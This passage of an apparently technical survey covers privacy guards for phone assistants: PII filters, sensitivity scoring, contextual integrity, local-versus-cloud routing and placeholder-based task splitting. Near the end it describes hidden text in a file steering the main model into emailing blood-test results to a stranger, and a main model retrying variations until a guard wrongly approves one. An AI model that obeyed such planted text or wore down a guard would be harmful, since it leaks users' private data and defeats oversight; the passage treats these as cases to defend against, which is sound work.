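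Uppala (2026) tested the model independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. The table shows F1 scores for complete items in English or mixed-language text. Presidio is the rule-based tool described above, GLiNER is a small model that looks for the types of data a developer names, and GPT-4o is a cloud model included for comparison.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
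| PII-Masking-300k | 85.5% | 43.1% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Customer support | 59.6% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 42.0% |
| Financial documents | 55.4% | 38.8% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Medical questions | 46.4% | 27.3% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| Legal questions | 45.3% | 28.5% | 50.2% | 58.7% |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all five tests, but its lead over the other models disappeared on medical and legal text. Its precision on the medical questions was 32.4%, so about two in three of the items it marked didn't match the labels. Some of those would have been other people's names, which the test doesn't count. Across all the tests, the filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on names and physical addresses, whose forms vary more between cultures.

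Uppala also found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older encoder, could beat Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k after training on 500 labelled examples. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, which got credit for any overlap with the correct item, while Privacy Filter had to match the item's exact boundaries.

The evidence on other alphabets conflicts. In OpenAI's own tests with artificial text, the filter had an F1 of 87.8% in Arabic and 89.5% in Russian. Uppala measured 4% for names in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 3% in Ukrainian. The two tests used different languages, and Uppala's text came from encyclopedia-like sources, where many names belong to public figures whom the filter is supposed to ignore. Even in English, the filter scored only 39.7% on Uppala's test. A phone maker would need to test the filter on private messages in each language to find out which figures are more realistic.

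OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial work. A sample email in the release announcement illustrates why, because the filter masks the date of a product launch even though its date category covers only dates that identify a private person.

### Sensitive text without a name

A perfect PII detector would still miss many private messages. "I start chemotherapy on Monday, so please move my calls" contains no name or number, but it reveals an illness. If the user sends it from an account, the company running the service also knows whose illness it is.

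Facts that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when they appear together. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a user who is 67, had a stent fitted at a named hospital three months ago, takes aspirin daily and wants advice on exercise. If the hospital fits 50 stents a month and one patient in 30 is 67, only one or two people would fit the description. The hospital's name narrows the search much more than the aspirin, which is routine after a stent. Deleting every detail would protect the patient but leave a cloud model unable to give useful advice.

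*Prεεmpt* (2025), which cleans prompts on the user's device, handles only words that are sensitive on their own. It deliberately excludes cases such as a conversation that gradually reveals a user's mental health. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* cites research in which language models worked out personal details from text that seemed innocuous.

A guard can instead rate the sensitivity of the whole text. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) trained small encoders to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The scale covers subjects such as health and legal trouble as well as names. A large model, Mistral Large 3, rated about 200,000 English texts, including emails, reviews and posts about mental health, and the encoders learned to reproduce its ratings.

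The researchers then compared the encoders with people's ratings of 250 other texts. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Model | Parameters | Agreement with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin, small version | 17 million | 0.708 |
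| Ettin, larger version | 150 million | 0.737 |
| Mistral 7B, without this training | 7 billion | 0.563 |
| Mistral Large 3, the teacher | 675 billion | 0.716 |

At 8 bits per parameter, the smallest encoder would take about 17 MB, so memory wouldn't be a problem on a phone, though the study doesn't include phone timings. The larger encoder's lead over its teacher is small, and Loiseau and colleagues think it may come from training that smoothed out random variation in the teacher's ratings.

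The larger encoder also rated European court cases with different details hidden. The original documents averaged 3.25. Hiding names and other direct identifiers lowered the average only to 2.91, and hiding indirect details, such as ages and professions, lowered it to 3.02. Hiding both lowered it to 1.39. These ratings suggest that hiding direct identifiers alone leaves most of the apparent sensitivity in place, but they don't measure whether anyone could identify the people involved.

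The encoder would give the blood-test file the same rating whether it was going to a doctor or an advertiser, because its input doesn't include the recipient.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory called contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Under this theory, no piece of data is private or public regardless of context. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) lists five things that determine whether a flow is appropriate: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the terms of sharing. The terms include the purpose and any conditions, such as confidentiality.

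| Part | Blood test sent to Dr Lee | Blood test sent to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient, through the phone's assistant | The patient, through the phone's assistant |
| Recipient | The patient's doctor | A company that sells advertising |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Blood test results | Blood test results |
| Terms of sharing | In confidence, for medical care | For targeting advertisements, perhaps with resale |
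| Is it appropriate? | Yes | No, unless the patient knowingly agreed |

The file is identical in both cases, so a guard that reads only the file can't tell them apart. The intended use and the owner of the results also matter. If Dr Lee wanted to show the results in a public lecture, the recipient's name would stay the same but the terms of sharing would change. If the results belonged to the user's sister, her wishes would matter as well as the user's.

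The theory also applies to individual parts of a request. In an example from *AirGapAgent* (2024), an assistant booking a restaurant may share the user's phone number and food allergies but should not share other health conditions.

To apply the theory, a guard needs more than the text of a message. The recipient is in the proposed tool call, and the user's contacts may show that Dr Lee is a doctor. The purpose is often in the user's sentence. The terms are the hardest to identify because people rarely state them, so the guard has to assume the usual ones for that kind of relationship.

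Whether a detail is sensitive can also depend on earlier messages. If a user has already told a shop's assistant their age and hospital, mentioning a stent could complete an inappropriate disclosure. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) gives a model the five parts of a proposed flow and what the recipient already knows, and the model checks whether the new information would complete such a disclosure. It doesn't treat past sharing as permission for the new flow. The judges were cloud models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the paper doesn't show that a model on a phone could do the same.

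### Can small models judge context?

Lan and colleagues tested models small enough to run locally. The models did the user's task themselves rather than acting as separate guards, but they had to make the same decision a guard makes about what to share.

GPT-4 wrote 729 imaginary tasks, such as sending an email to book a venue. Each task mixed details that the recipient needed, such as the event date and number of guests, with details that the assistant should withhold, such as the user's medical history. The researchers trained the models on 590 tasks and set aside 73 for the final test.

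During training, each answer in the correct format earned a score:

score = share of needed details included − share of restricted details included

An answer that included three of four needed details and one of two restricted ones would score 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Sharing everything and sharing nothing both score 0, so a model can't do well by always doing one or the other. The training also required the model to write out its reasoning about each detail before answering.

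| Model | Leaked nothing, before → after training | Included everything needed, before → after | Both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.5% → 59.4% | 35.9% → 43.7% | 4.7% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 31.2% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 51.6% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
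| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

Training helped every model, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed the untrained version twice its size. But the two smallest models, the only ones that would fit easily on most phones, still leaked something in about four tasks out of ten. With so few test tasks, one answer changes a score by more than a percentage point. The scoring also looked only for exact keywords, so a model that wrote "takes insulin" instead of "diabetes" could reveal the illness without losing points.

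The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, where training reduced leaks by up to 40%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes PrivacyLens as 493 scenarios drawn from privacy rules, surveys of ordinary people and academic research. Larger models still seem to do better, since *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that leading models leaked less and completed tasks better than much smaller open models. But *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test on company documents where neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem.

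A guard's task is easier than that of these models because it only has to judge a finished message. Snowflake found, using 3,000 artificial items, that a small model without specific training can still struggle to choose from a list of labels. A quarter of the items contained personal data, a quarter health data, a quarter confidential information that could affect a share price, and the rest none of these.

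| Model | Sensitive items caught | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (cloud) | 99.96% | 0.80% |
| Jev (cloud) | 98.80% | 17.87% |
| decider-2b (open) | 60.89% | 18.40% |
| Laya (open) | 11.91% | 8.00% |

The two open models, which are the ones a developer could run locally, missed far too much to decide alone what is sensitive. The much smaller Ettin encoders were trained for this task and did well on their own test. Training may therefore matter more than size, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Even Snowflake's own cloud classifier had trouble with context. It always gave the same label to two items that differed only in the table they came from.

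### Whose standard should it use?

Every accuracy figure above depends on someone's decision about what counts as sensitive. That could be the law's standard, an employer's or the user's.

Laws have the advantage of being written down. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) lists tests that take their answers from the American health privacy law HIPAA, the European Union's GDPR and the American children's privacy law COPPA. *Privacy Conductor* describes a test that uses real court decisions. A legal standard suits a guard on a hospital's phones, but it is less useful for the blood-test request because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. A patient can email the results to anyone, even by mistake, without breaking it.

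An employer's standard covers information that is not personal, such as an unannounced product or a confidential sales figure. None of Privacy Filter's eight categories would include an unannounced product. Employers also have reasons to be stricter than their staff would like. On a phone used for both work and private life, a guard that reports sensitive messages to the company could expose an employee's illness or job search.

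The user's own standard best fits the purpose of a personal guard, but users disagree with each other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate 20 texts each, and Loiseau and colleagues later used these ratings. Overall agreement was only 0.39. It was 0.49 among North Americans and 0.31 among Africans, so even people from the same continent often disagreed.

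Training a guard on average ratings hides these differences. The larger Ettin encoder had an agreement of 0.737 with the average person but 0.514 with individuals, about the same as the agreement between two people. Models can also rate text as more sensitive than people do. In Meisenbacher and colleagues' study, people most often chose the two lowest ratings, while the 13 language models tended towards the middle of the scale. A guard that copied the models might interrupt users over messages they consider harmless. The choice of model also matters more at small sizes. Two models with 1 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.83 for the two largest open models in the study.

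A guard could learn what a user considers sensitive from their past choices, but the permissions study by Wu and colleagues showed that people often share data a task doesn't need. A reasonable compromise is to start from an average standard, let users make it stricter or looser for their own data, and keep any legal or workplace rules as a minimum. This still doesn't account for the preferences of other people whose data the user shares. A user who asks for advice about a friend's depression may be comfortable sharing the details, but the friend has had no chance to set a preference on that phone.

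## When may a request leave the device for a cloud model?

Once a guard has estimated how sensitive a request is, policy code has to decide where the request goes. It has five options:

- answer with the local model, which keeps the text on the device
- send the request to a cloud model unchanged
- redact the request and then send it
- ask the user
- refuse

Cloud models usually give better answers, so keeping every request on the phone protects the owner's data but makes the phone less helpful. Redacting a request before sending it exposes less private data and keeps some of the benefit of the cloud model, but redaction can miss private details or remove details the model needs. Refusing a request rarely makes sense for privacy reasons alone, because answering it locally discloses just as little and may still help the user.

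### A rule based on expected cost

Policy code can compare sending, redacting and answering locally by their expected cost, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The calculation needs five numbers:

- **p** is the probability that the text is sensitive.
- **L** is the cost of disclosing a sensitive text.
- **Q** is the quality lost if the local model does the task.
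- **m** is the probability that redaction misses the sensitive part.
- **R** is the quality lost when the cloud model works from a redacted text.

The expected costs are:

cost of sending = p × L

cost of redacting and sending = p × m × L + R

cost of answering locally = Q

The units don't matter as long as they are the same throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that L = 50, Q = 1, m = 0.02 and R = 0.3. Disclosing one sensitive text is then as bad as getting 50 weaker answers. The table applies these values to three requests with invented probabilities.

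| Request | p | Send | Redact and send | Answer locally | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a blood count measures | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Send |
| Suggest questions for a hospital follow-up | 10% | 5.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Redact and send |
| Summarise my blood test results | 95% | 47.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Answer locally |

The best option changes where two costs are equal:

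sending and redacting cost the same when p = R ÷ (L × (1 − m)) = 0.3 ÷ 49, or about 0.6%

redacting and answering locally cost the same when p = (Q − R) ÷ (m × L) = 0.7 ÷ 1, or 70%

With these values, policy code should send the request if p is below about 0.6%, redact it if p is between 0.6% and 70%, and answer locally above that. Other values can give very different thresholds:

| Change to the example | Send | Redact and send | Answer locally |
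|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 70% | Above 70% |
| Disclosure does less harm (L = 5) | Below 6% | Above 6% | Never |
| Disclosure does more harm (L = 500) | Below 0.06% | 0.06% to 7% | Above 7% |
| Redaction misses more (m = 0.2) | Below 0.75% | 0.75% to 7% | Above 7% |
| The local model is much weaker (Q = 5) | Below 0.6% | Above 0.6% | Never |
| Redaction ruins the answer (R = 1) | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |

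The redaction miss rate can be much higher than 2%. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed about 2% of the personal data in one public test but about 20% in medical and legal questions. The rule also has to use the miss rate for a whole request rather than a single item. If a letter contains ten private details and the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, it has about an 18% chance of missing at least one.

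The probability p has to be well calibrated, particularly near the lowest threshold. Suppose a guard gives a group of texts a 0.5% chance of being sensitive when the true figure is 5%. Policy code would send them at an expected loss of 2.5 each, compared with 0.35 for redaction. Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data, because only about 5 in 1,000 texts correctly scored at 0.5% are sensitive.

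Asking the user adds another cost, A, for the interruption. If the user always knows whether the text is sensitive, the phone can send it when it is harmless and keep it local when it is not:

cost of asking = A + p × Q

In the original example, the expected loss is A + p for asking and 0.3 + p for redacting, so asking is better whenever A, the loss from an interruption, is below 0.3. If A is 0.2, the phone should ask about every request with a probability between about 0.4% and 80%. That could mean dozens of prompts a day and cause permission fatigue. Policy code therefore can't use a fixed loss for each prompt, or depend on users' answers staying reliable however often they are asked.

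### Routing by fixed rules

Some software already routes requests by sensitivity without estimating a probability. LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's apps and the language models they use. According to LiteLLM's *Sensitive Data Routing (Built-in Guardrail)*, that company lists patterns and keywords to look for, such as card numbers, email addresses or the word "confidential". If a request contains a match, the gateway sends it to a model on the company's own servers instead of a cloud model. It never blocks or redacts anything, so the user can keep working.

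By default, the rest of the conversation also stays on the company's servers for up to four hours, even if later messages contain no matches. This helps with follow-up questions such as "Is that serious?", which contain no sensitive words but may depend on private details from earlier. This works only if the app sends the gateway the same session label with every message. Otherwise, the gateway checks each request separately.

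A phone could use the same method with its local model, but the rules effectively set p to 0 or 1. They would send "I start chemotherapy on Monday" to the cloud because it contains no card number or keyword, but would keep a question about how to spell "confidential" on the phone. A guard model could check the requests that the rules let through.

### Sharing a task between the device and the cloud

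A device can also keep the private details and give the cloud model only part of the work. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distorts private details before sending a request, while PAPILLON (2025) has a local model reword the request. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the details with labelled placeholders. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called PriCon to disguise the task itself.

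| System | Work on the device | Work in the cloud | What the cloud provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Picks a route, distorts names and places, writes the final answer | Writes an outline | Distorted text, or the original if the risk seems low |
| PAPILLON | Rewords the request, interprets the reply | Answers the reworded request | A paraphrase |
| PAAC | Inserts placeholders, runs tools, condenses results, writes the final answer | Plans each step | Text with placeholders such as BALANCE |
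| PriCon | Turns the task into a different one, translates the solution back | Solves the substitute task | An unrelated problem with the same mathematical solution |

#### PRISM

PRISM is the only one of the four that also decides whether a request needs protection. It searches the text for names, places and similar items, gives each type a weight, and adds up the weights to get a risk score. It also checks for a named person or a word such as "I". For example, "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" and "Which country is Tokyo located in?" both mention Tokyo, but only the first reveals anything about the user.

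A small classifier uses these signals to estimate probabilities for three routes: cloud only, local only, and shared. PRISM takes the most likely route. The check for "I" would miss some private requests. For example, "What are the side effects of lithium?" mentions no person, but it could still suggest that the account holder has bipolar disorder.

On the shared route, PRISM uses randomised response, which sometimes keeps the true value and otherwise replaces it with a random one. It does this first for the type of each item and then for the item itself. The chance of keeping the true type is:

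chance = exp(ε) ÷ (exp(ε) + K − 1)

K is the number of possible types, and a larger ε means less noise and weaker privacy. The main experiments used an ε of 0.3 for the type. With ten types, "Tokyo" would keep the label "location" about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

The cloud model might therefore receive a request to plan two days in "Emma" instead of Tokyo. In the paper's example, it returns an outline with general exploration, a museum or park, and casual dining. The local model still has the original request, so it can fill in places in Tokyo if it has enough information about the city.

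PRISM guarantees a limit on what the provider can learn about each item it distorts, but it can't protect items that its first step misses. For very sensitive items such as names, its formula assigns a larger ε to the type, so the type gets less noise and the name itself gets more. The paper incorrectly describes this as hiding the type more thoroughly.

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The local models had 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters and ran on a laptop graphics card. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

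| Method | Time | Energy used by the device | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 5.1 seconds | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 seconds | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Distorting every detected item, then sending | 21.2 seconds | 1,771 J | 5.94 |
| Local only | 17.8 seconds | 1,574 J | 5.09 |

Compared with cloud answers, local answers scored about 3 points lower and PRISM's scored about 1.3 points lower. PRISM's figures are averages over all three routes, including harmless questions that it sent to the cloud unchanged, so the loss on the shared route alone was probably larger. The paper doesn't measure how much private information reached the cloud.

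#### PAPILLON and PAAC

PAPILLON's approach is flexible because a model can reword almost anything, including private facts that have no fixed form. But the cloud model receives only a paraphrase, which may omit details needed for an exact tool call. The local model also has to interpret the reply and match it to the original request.

PAAC avoids this with placeholders that show what each hidden value is for. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user gives Alice's bank balance ($1,234) and her rent ($1,000) and asks how much she will have left after paying it. PAAC handles such a request as follows:

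1. A local model finds the private details, using a checklist that the user can edit, and proposes a placeholder for each, such as BALANCE or RENT.
2. Ordinary code puts the original values back into the proposed text and checks that the result matches the request. If it doesn't, the code keeps only the replacements whose values it can find in the request.
3. The cloud model receives the masked text and plans a tool call, "subtract(BALANCE, RENT)".
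4. The device inserts the real numbers and runs the calculation.
5. The local model condenses the result into a few findings. The device masks any private details in them and sends them to the cloud model, which plans the next step.
6. Once both models judge the task complete, the local model writes the final answer.

The code keeps a permanent list of replacements for the task. Once a name is on the list, the code masks it in every later step, even if the local model overlooks it or follows a malicious instruction in a tool's output. The code doesn't mask details that the local model hasn't found.

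Placeholders also have an advantage over false numbers. If PAAC changed the balance to $1,500 and the rent to $980, the cloud model could subtract the rent from the balance and return $520, which would be wrong. With the placeholders BALANCE and RENT, it has to send the subtraction to the device.

The provider still learns that the request involves a balance and a rent payment, because PAAC doesn't try to hide the type of information. For the blood-test request, a placeholder such as DIAGNOSIS would reveal that the user had a diagnosis. PAAC hides details only from the cloud model, so a remote booking service that needs the user's name to make a reservation receives the real name.

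The researchers compared PAAC with PAPILLON and PRISM, which they adapted for tasks with tools. They used Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the cloud model. The table shows results under the strictest privacy policy on simulated airline and shop tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. "Leaked" is the share of private items that were still in the text sent to the cloud. The last row shows Gemini alone, with a simpler filter that uses fixed patterns and a name detector.

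| System | Airline: leaked | Airline: completed | Shop: leaked | Shop: completed | GAIA: leaked | GAIA: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | 15.7% | 64.0% | 16.2% | 58.5% | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| PRISM | 56.4% | 48.0% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 47.0% | 16.7% |
| PAPILLON | 94.4% | 54.7% | 95.5% | 39.8% | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| Gemini with the simpler filter | 49.9% | 66.7% | 51.5% | 28.4% | 15.1% | 23.3% |

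PAAC leaked far less than the others on the airline and shop tasks. On GAIA, the simpler filter leaked less than PAAC and PAPILLON completed slightly more tasks, but with only 20 tasks, each one changes a single run's completion rate by 5 percentage points. PAPILLON's leakage was very high partly because a 4-billion-parameter model had to do all the rewording. These results come from a competing system's developers and may not reflect how well PAPILLON works in its intended setting.

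The better filter depends on the type of data. On school maths problems, where the private items were numbers, the simpler filter leaked 9.7% and PAAC leaked 13.4%. On stories with people's names, the simpler filter leaked 39.4% and PAAC leaked none. A phone could combine the two filters, using patterns for numbers and a model for everything else.

Strict protection lowered PAAC's completion rate from 84.7% with no protection to 64.0% on the airline tasks, from 89.8% to 58.5% on the shop tasks, and from 58.3% to 31.7% on GAIA. Its redaction missed more and reduced quality more than the example values in the cost rule suggest. With a miss rate of 16% to 20% and no other change, the point at which local answers become better would fall from 70% to between 7% and 9%.

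However, sharing the work did increase the number of tasks completed. Without any protection, PAAC completed 89.8% of the shop tasks, while Gemini alone completed 59.6%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to the local model's short summaries of tool results. They ran that model on a data-centre graphics card, so the study doesn't show whether a phone could produce the summaries quickly enough.

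Hiding place names can also make travel planning fail. A cloud model that receives "Plan three days in CITY" instead of "Plan three days in Tokyo" can't use its information about Tokyo. PAAC can then work only if the device has tools to search the web, read maps and look up flights. The cloud model can send the device the query "museums in CITY", and the device can insert the real name before searching. A guard could let users reveal the destination but still hide their names, dates and hotel. That would be a reasonable exception for most holidays, but not for a trip to a specialist clinic.

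#### Disguising the task

Hiding names and numbers may not hide what the user is trying to do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a health authority that asks how to divide scarce medical supplies between hospitals. The request suggests a public-health emergency even if every hospital, quantity and priority is hidden. A request to restructure a small company's debts would be similarly revealing.

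PriCon turns the task into a different problem with the same solution. To hide only the setting, it could replace hospitals and medical supplies with computing jobs and processors. The cloud provider would see that someone was allocating limited resources but wouldn't know they were medical.

PriCon can also hide the allocation by presenting it as a search for the shortest route through a network. Suppose an authority has three ventilators for two hospitals. Each step through the network represents a hospital, and each point represents the number of ventilators allocated so far. A route from 0 to 2 to 3 gives two ventilators to the first hospital and one to the second. The length of each step depends on how badly that hospital's shortage would affect patients, so the shortest route gives the best allocation. The cloud model provides a method for finding such a route, and the local model applies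 it to the real hospitals.

Before the device sends anything to the cloud model, a local reviewer checks that the disguised problem reveals neither the private values nor the task, and that the device can translate the solution back. If the local model later gets stuck, it sends a request for help phrased in terms of the disguised problem.

The researchers tested PriCon on 100 tasks that the local models couldn't reliably solve alone, including budgeting, logic puzzles and programming. They asked the cloud model to guess the real setting and operation from everything it had received. The table shows how often its first guess got both right and the number of exchanges per task. The ranges cover three local models.

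| Method | Both guessed correctly | Exchanges with the cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Send the task unchanged | 95–98% | 1 |
| Remove sensitive values | 93–96% | 1 |
| Hide the task among 20 decoys | 3–4% | 36–40 |
| PriCon, hiding setting and operation | 0% | 6.6–7.2 |

Removing the values barely helped. Decoys worked much better, although the cloud model still guessed the operation alone 18% to 30% of the time. PriCon needed fewer exchanges than the decoys but used 3.6 to 5.1 times as many tokens as sending the task directly.

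Every method, including sending the task unchanged, solved every task correctly, so the test can't show how much disguising a task might reduce answer quality on harder problems. One of the models used as the local model was GPT-4o mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers. A model small enough to run on a phone might not be able to do the mathematical rewriting, which seems at least as hard as some of the tasks.

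According to Wang and colleagues, the method also works poorly for factual questions, such as those about the effects of a drug, because the answer depends on the information the user wants to hide. For example, "What does a high ferritin level mean?" can't become a question about computer networks. The phone could instead answer it from a local medical reference or send it without any details about the user.

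### What the route can reveal

A routing decision can reveal that a request is sensitive, even to someone who cannot read it. If a phone keeps only sensitive requests local, anyone who can see that a request stayed local knows it was sensitive.

On a personal phone, the cloud provider wouldn't normally see requests that stay on the device. The risk that routing records reveal a sensitive topic is greater if an employer manages the phone or an app reports which model answered each request. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed the documentation and code of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six could record which model handled a person's request without recording the text: OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS.

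OpenRouter and LiteLLM keep these records by default, and LiteLLM never deletes them unless the company changes a setting. If a company uses LiteLLM's rules to keep sensitive requests on its own servers, the model name in each record could show administrators which requests triggered a rule, even if the company has turned off logging of message text.

#### How much routers reveal in practice

Chen measured this kind of leakage using 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The study covered three routers. RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001 routed each request to either a strong, expensive model or a weaker, cheaper one, and the third router sorted requests by subject. None of them chose between local and cloud models on privacy grounds.

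Requests on sensitive subjects may be shorter or longer than others, and length can itself affect routing. Chen therefore compared each sensitive category with harmless requests of similar length:

gap = share of the category sent to the strong model − share of harmless requests of the same length sent to it

When RouteLLM was set to send half of all harmless requests to the strong model, it sent about 35% of harassment requests there, compared with about 54% of similar harmless ones. It also sent self-harm requests there less often than similar harmless ones, by about 19 percentage points. These figures exclude prompts that Chen had already seen in earlier analysis. With those prompts included, the gaps were 32 points for harassment and 24 for self-harm.

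A request's subject affected routing differently depending on the router. RouteLLM sent sexual requests to the strong model 10 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With notdiamond-0001, the gap between new self-harm prompts and harmless ones was too small to distinguish from zero. So a developer can't assume one router's results apply to another.

A single decision from a router like this is weak evidence of what a request contains. If 1% of requests are harassment, seeing that RouteLLM sent a request to the weak model would raise the probability that it is harassment to only about 1.4%. The decision is more informative when a router routes by sensitivity, because it then depends directly on what the user wants to hide.

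Routing decisions that each reveal little about a person can reveal more together. Chen tested whether an observer could identify people whose requests were at least 20% medical by counting how many of their first 20 requests went to the strong model. The AUC was 0.71, meaning that this method would rank a randomly chosen person from that group above a randomly chosen person with no medical requests 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

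The result is exploratory. It fell short of Chen's preset target of 0.75, and the language model that labelled the medical requests failed an accuracy check. The router that classified requests by subject gave an AUC of 0.92 when the observer could see its "health" label. Chen considers 0.92 an upper estimate because the router's labels also helped select the requests that the language model reviewed.

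#### Defences

The most effective defence on individual requests adjusted the router so that each sensitive category reached the strong model as often as other requests of the same length. This removed the 33-point gap that Chen had measured for medical requests when the labels were perfect, but only about half of it when a lightweight classifier supplied them. On a separate test with known answers, the change reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

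Other defences did less well against an observer who follows one person over time. Using the same model for a whole conversation lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.69, while using one model for each person lowered it to 0.60. Chen also tried sending exactly half of each person's requests to each model. The router chose a model for the first request in each pair, and the second request went to the other model. This made the overall split the same for everyone, but an observer who looked only at the first request in each pair could still achieve an AUC of 0.73.

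A router that protects privacy has less freedom than the routers in the study. It can't send sensitive requests to the cloud just to make its records look balanced, but it can keep some harmless requests local. If every sensitive request stays local, the probability that a local request is sensitive is:

probability = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × h)

Here, s is the share of all requests that are sensitive, and h is the share of harmless requests that also stay local. Suppose 10% of requests are sensitive.

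| Harmless requests kept local | Probability that a local request is sensitive | Average quality cost per request (Q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 18% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Keeping half of the harmless requests on the phone makes the route much less revealing, but it also produces more weak answers. There would be fewer weak answers if the phone kept requests that its local model handles well, such as setting a timer. However, an observer who knew this rule could discount requests that looked easy from their length or timing.

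Mixing also becomes less effective as records accumulate. With h at 50%, a person with no sensitive requests would have about 500 local requests out of 1,000, while a person with 10% sensitive requests would have about 550. Random variation is usually about 16 requests, so an observer could notice the difference. Over 20 requests, the expected difference is only one, which an observer couldn't distinguish from chance.

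AVEC, a 2025 proposal, adds randomness to the choice between local and remote models and sets a mathematical limit on what that choice reveals. According to Chen, it was tested only in simulation. The direction of the randomness matters because a phone that sometimes reversed its decisions in both directions would send some sensitive requests to the cloud, which would disclose far more than the choice of model does.

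A record of the chosen model could reveal something about a request, even if the router can't see the request itself. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to let an outside company pick a model without seeing the request. A router on the user's own device doesn't need this protection, because the text doesn't leave the device during routing, but its record of chosen models could still reveal something. A phone can limit this risk by keeping its routing history on the device and deleting it after a short time.

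## How are the separate judgements turned into one action?

Policy code receives up to four judgements about a request and chooses what the phone does next. Merging them into one safety score would make that choice harder. The blood-test summary and the scam message need different responses, but a merged score may not distinguish them. Suppose the summary scores 0 for danger and 0.9 for sensitivity, while the scam message scores 0.9 for danger and 0 for sensitivity. Both have an average of 0.45 and a maximum of 0.9, so no threshold on either number can separate them.

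*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem with guards that label each tool call "safe" or "unsafe". An "unsafe" label can mean that the action is harmful in itself, so the guard should refuse it, or that this user might not want it, so the guard should ask them. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) separates "unsafe" actions from "unrelated" ones, which have nothing to do with the user's task.

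### Choosing between six actions

Policy code can allow a request, redact it, keep it local, ask the user or block it, as earlier sections described. A full guard also needs to be able to narrow a permission, for example from all files to one. Several of these actions can apply to the same request. The table shows the blood-test request and three variants of it.

| Request | Danger | Permissions | Sensitivity and cloud use | Action |
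|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email my blood test results to Dr Lee and book the earliest follow-up | Low | The main model asks to read all files but needs only one | High, but a cloud model can plan the task with placeholders | Narrow the permission, redact, then allow |
| The same, with an explanation of the results in the email | Low | As above | High, and the main model has to read the results | Narrow the permission and keep local |
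| The same, but the user has two contacts called Dr Lee | Low | The recipient is unclear | High, but placeholders still work | Ask which Dr Lee, then continue as in the first row |
| The same, but hidden text in the file leads the main model to propose a second email to a stranger | High | The user didn't ask for the second email | High, and the stranger has no reason to see the results | Block the second email |

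In the last row, policy code can still let the first email go to Dr Lee. But it should check the remaining tool calls more strictly, because the main model has already followed one malicious instruction.

One way to narrow a tool call is to have the main model revise it. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the program sends a flagged call back to the main model with the guard's feedback. The main model either stops or proposes a new call, which the guard checks again. *OSGuard* limits the number of attempts and ends the task if the guard approves none of them. Without a limit, the main model could keep trying variations until the guard wrongly approved one.

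Policy code can also edit the call itself. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, present a program that splits a proposed call into individual values, such as a date or a passport number. For each value, it estimates where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the receiving tool should have it. A fixed rule then chooses one of three actions:

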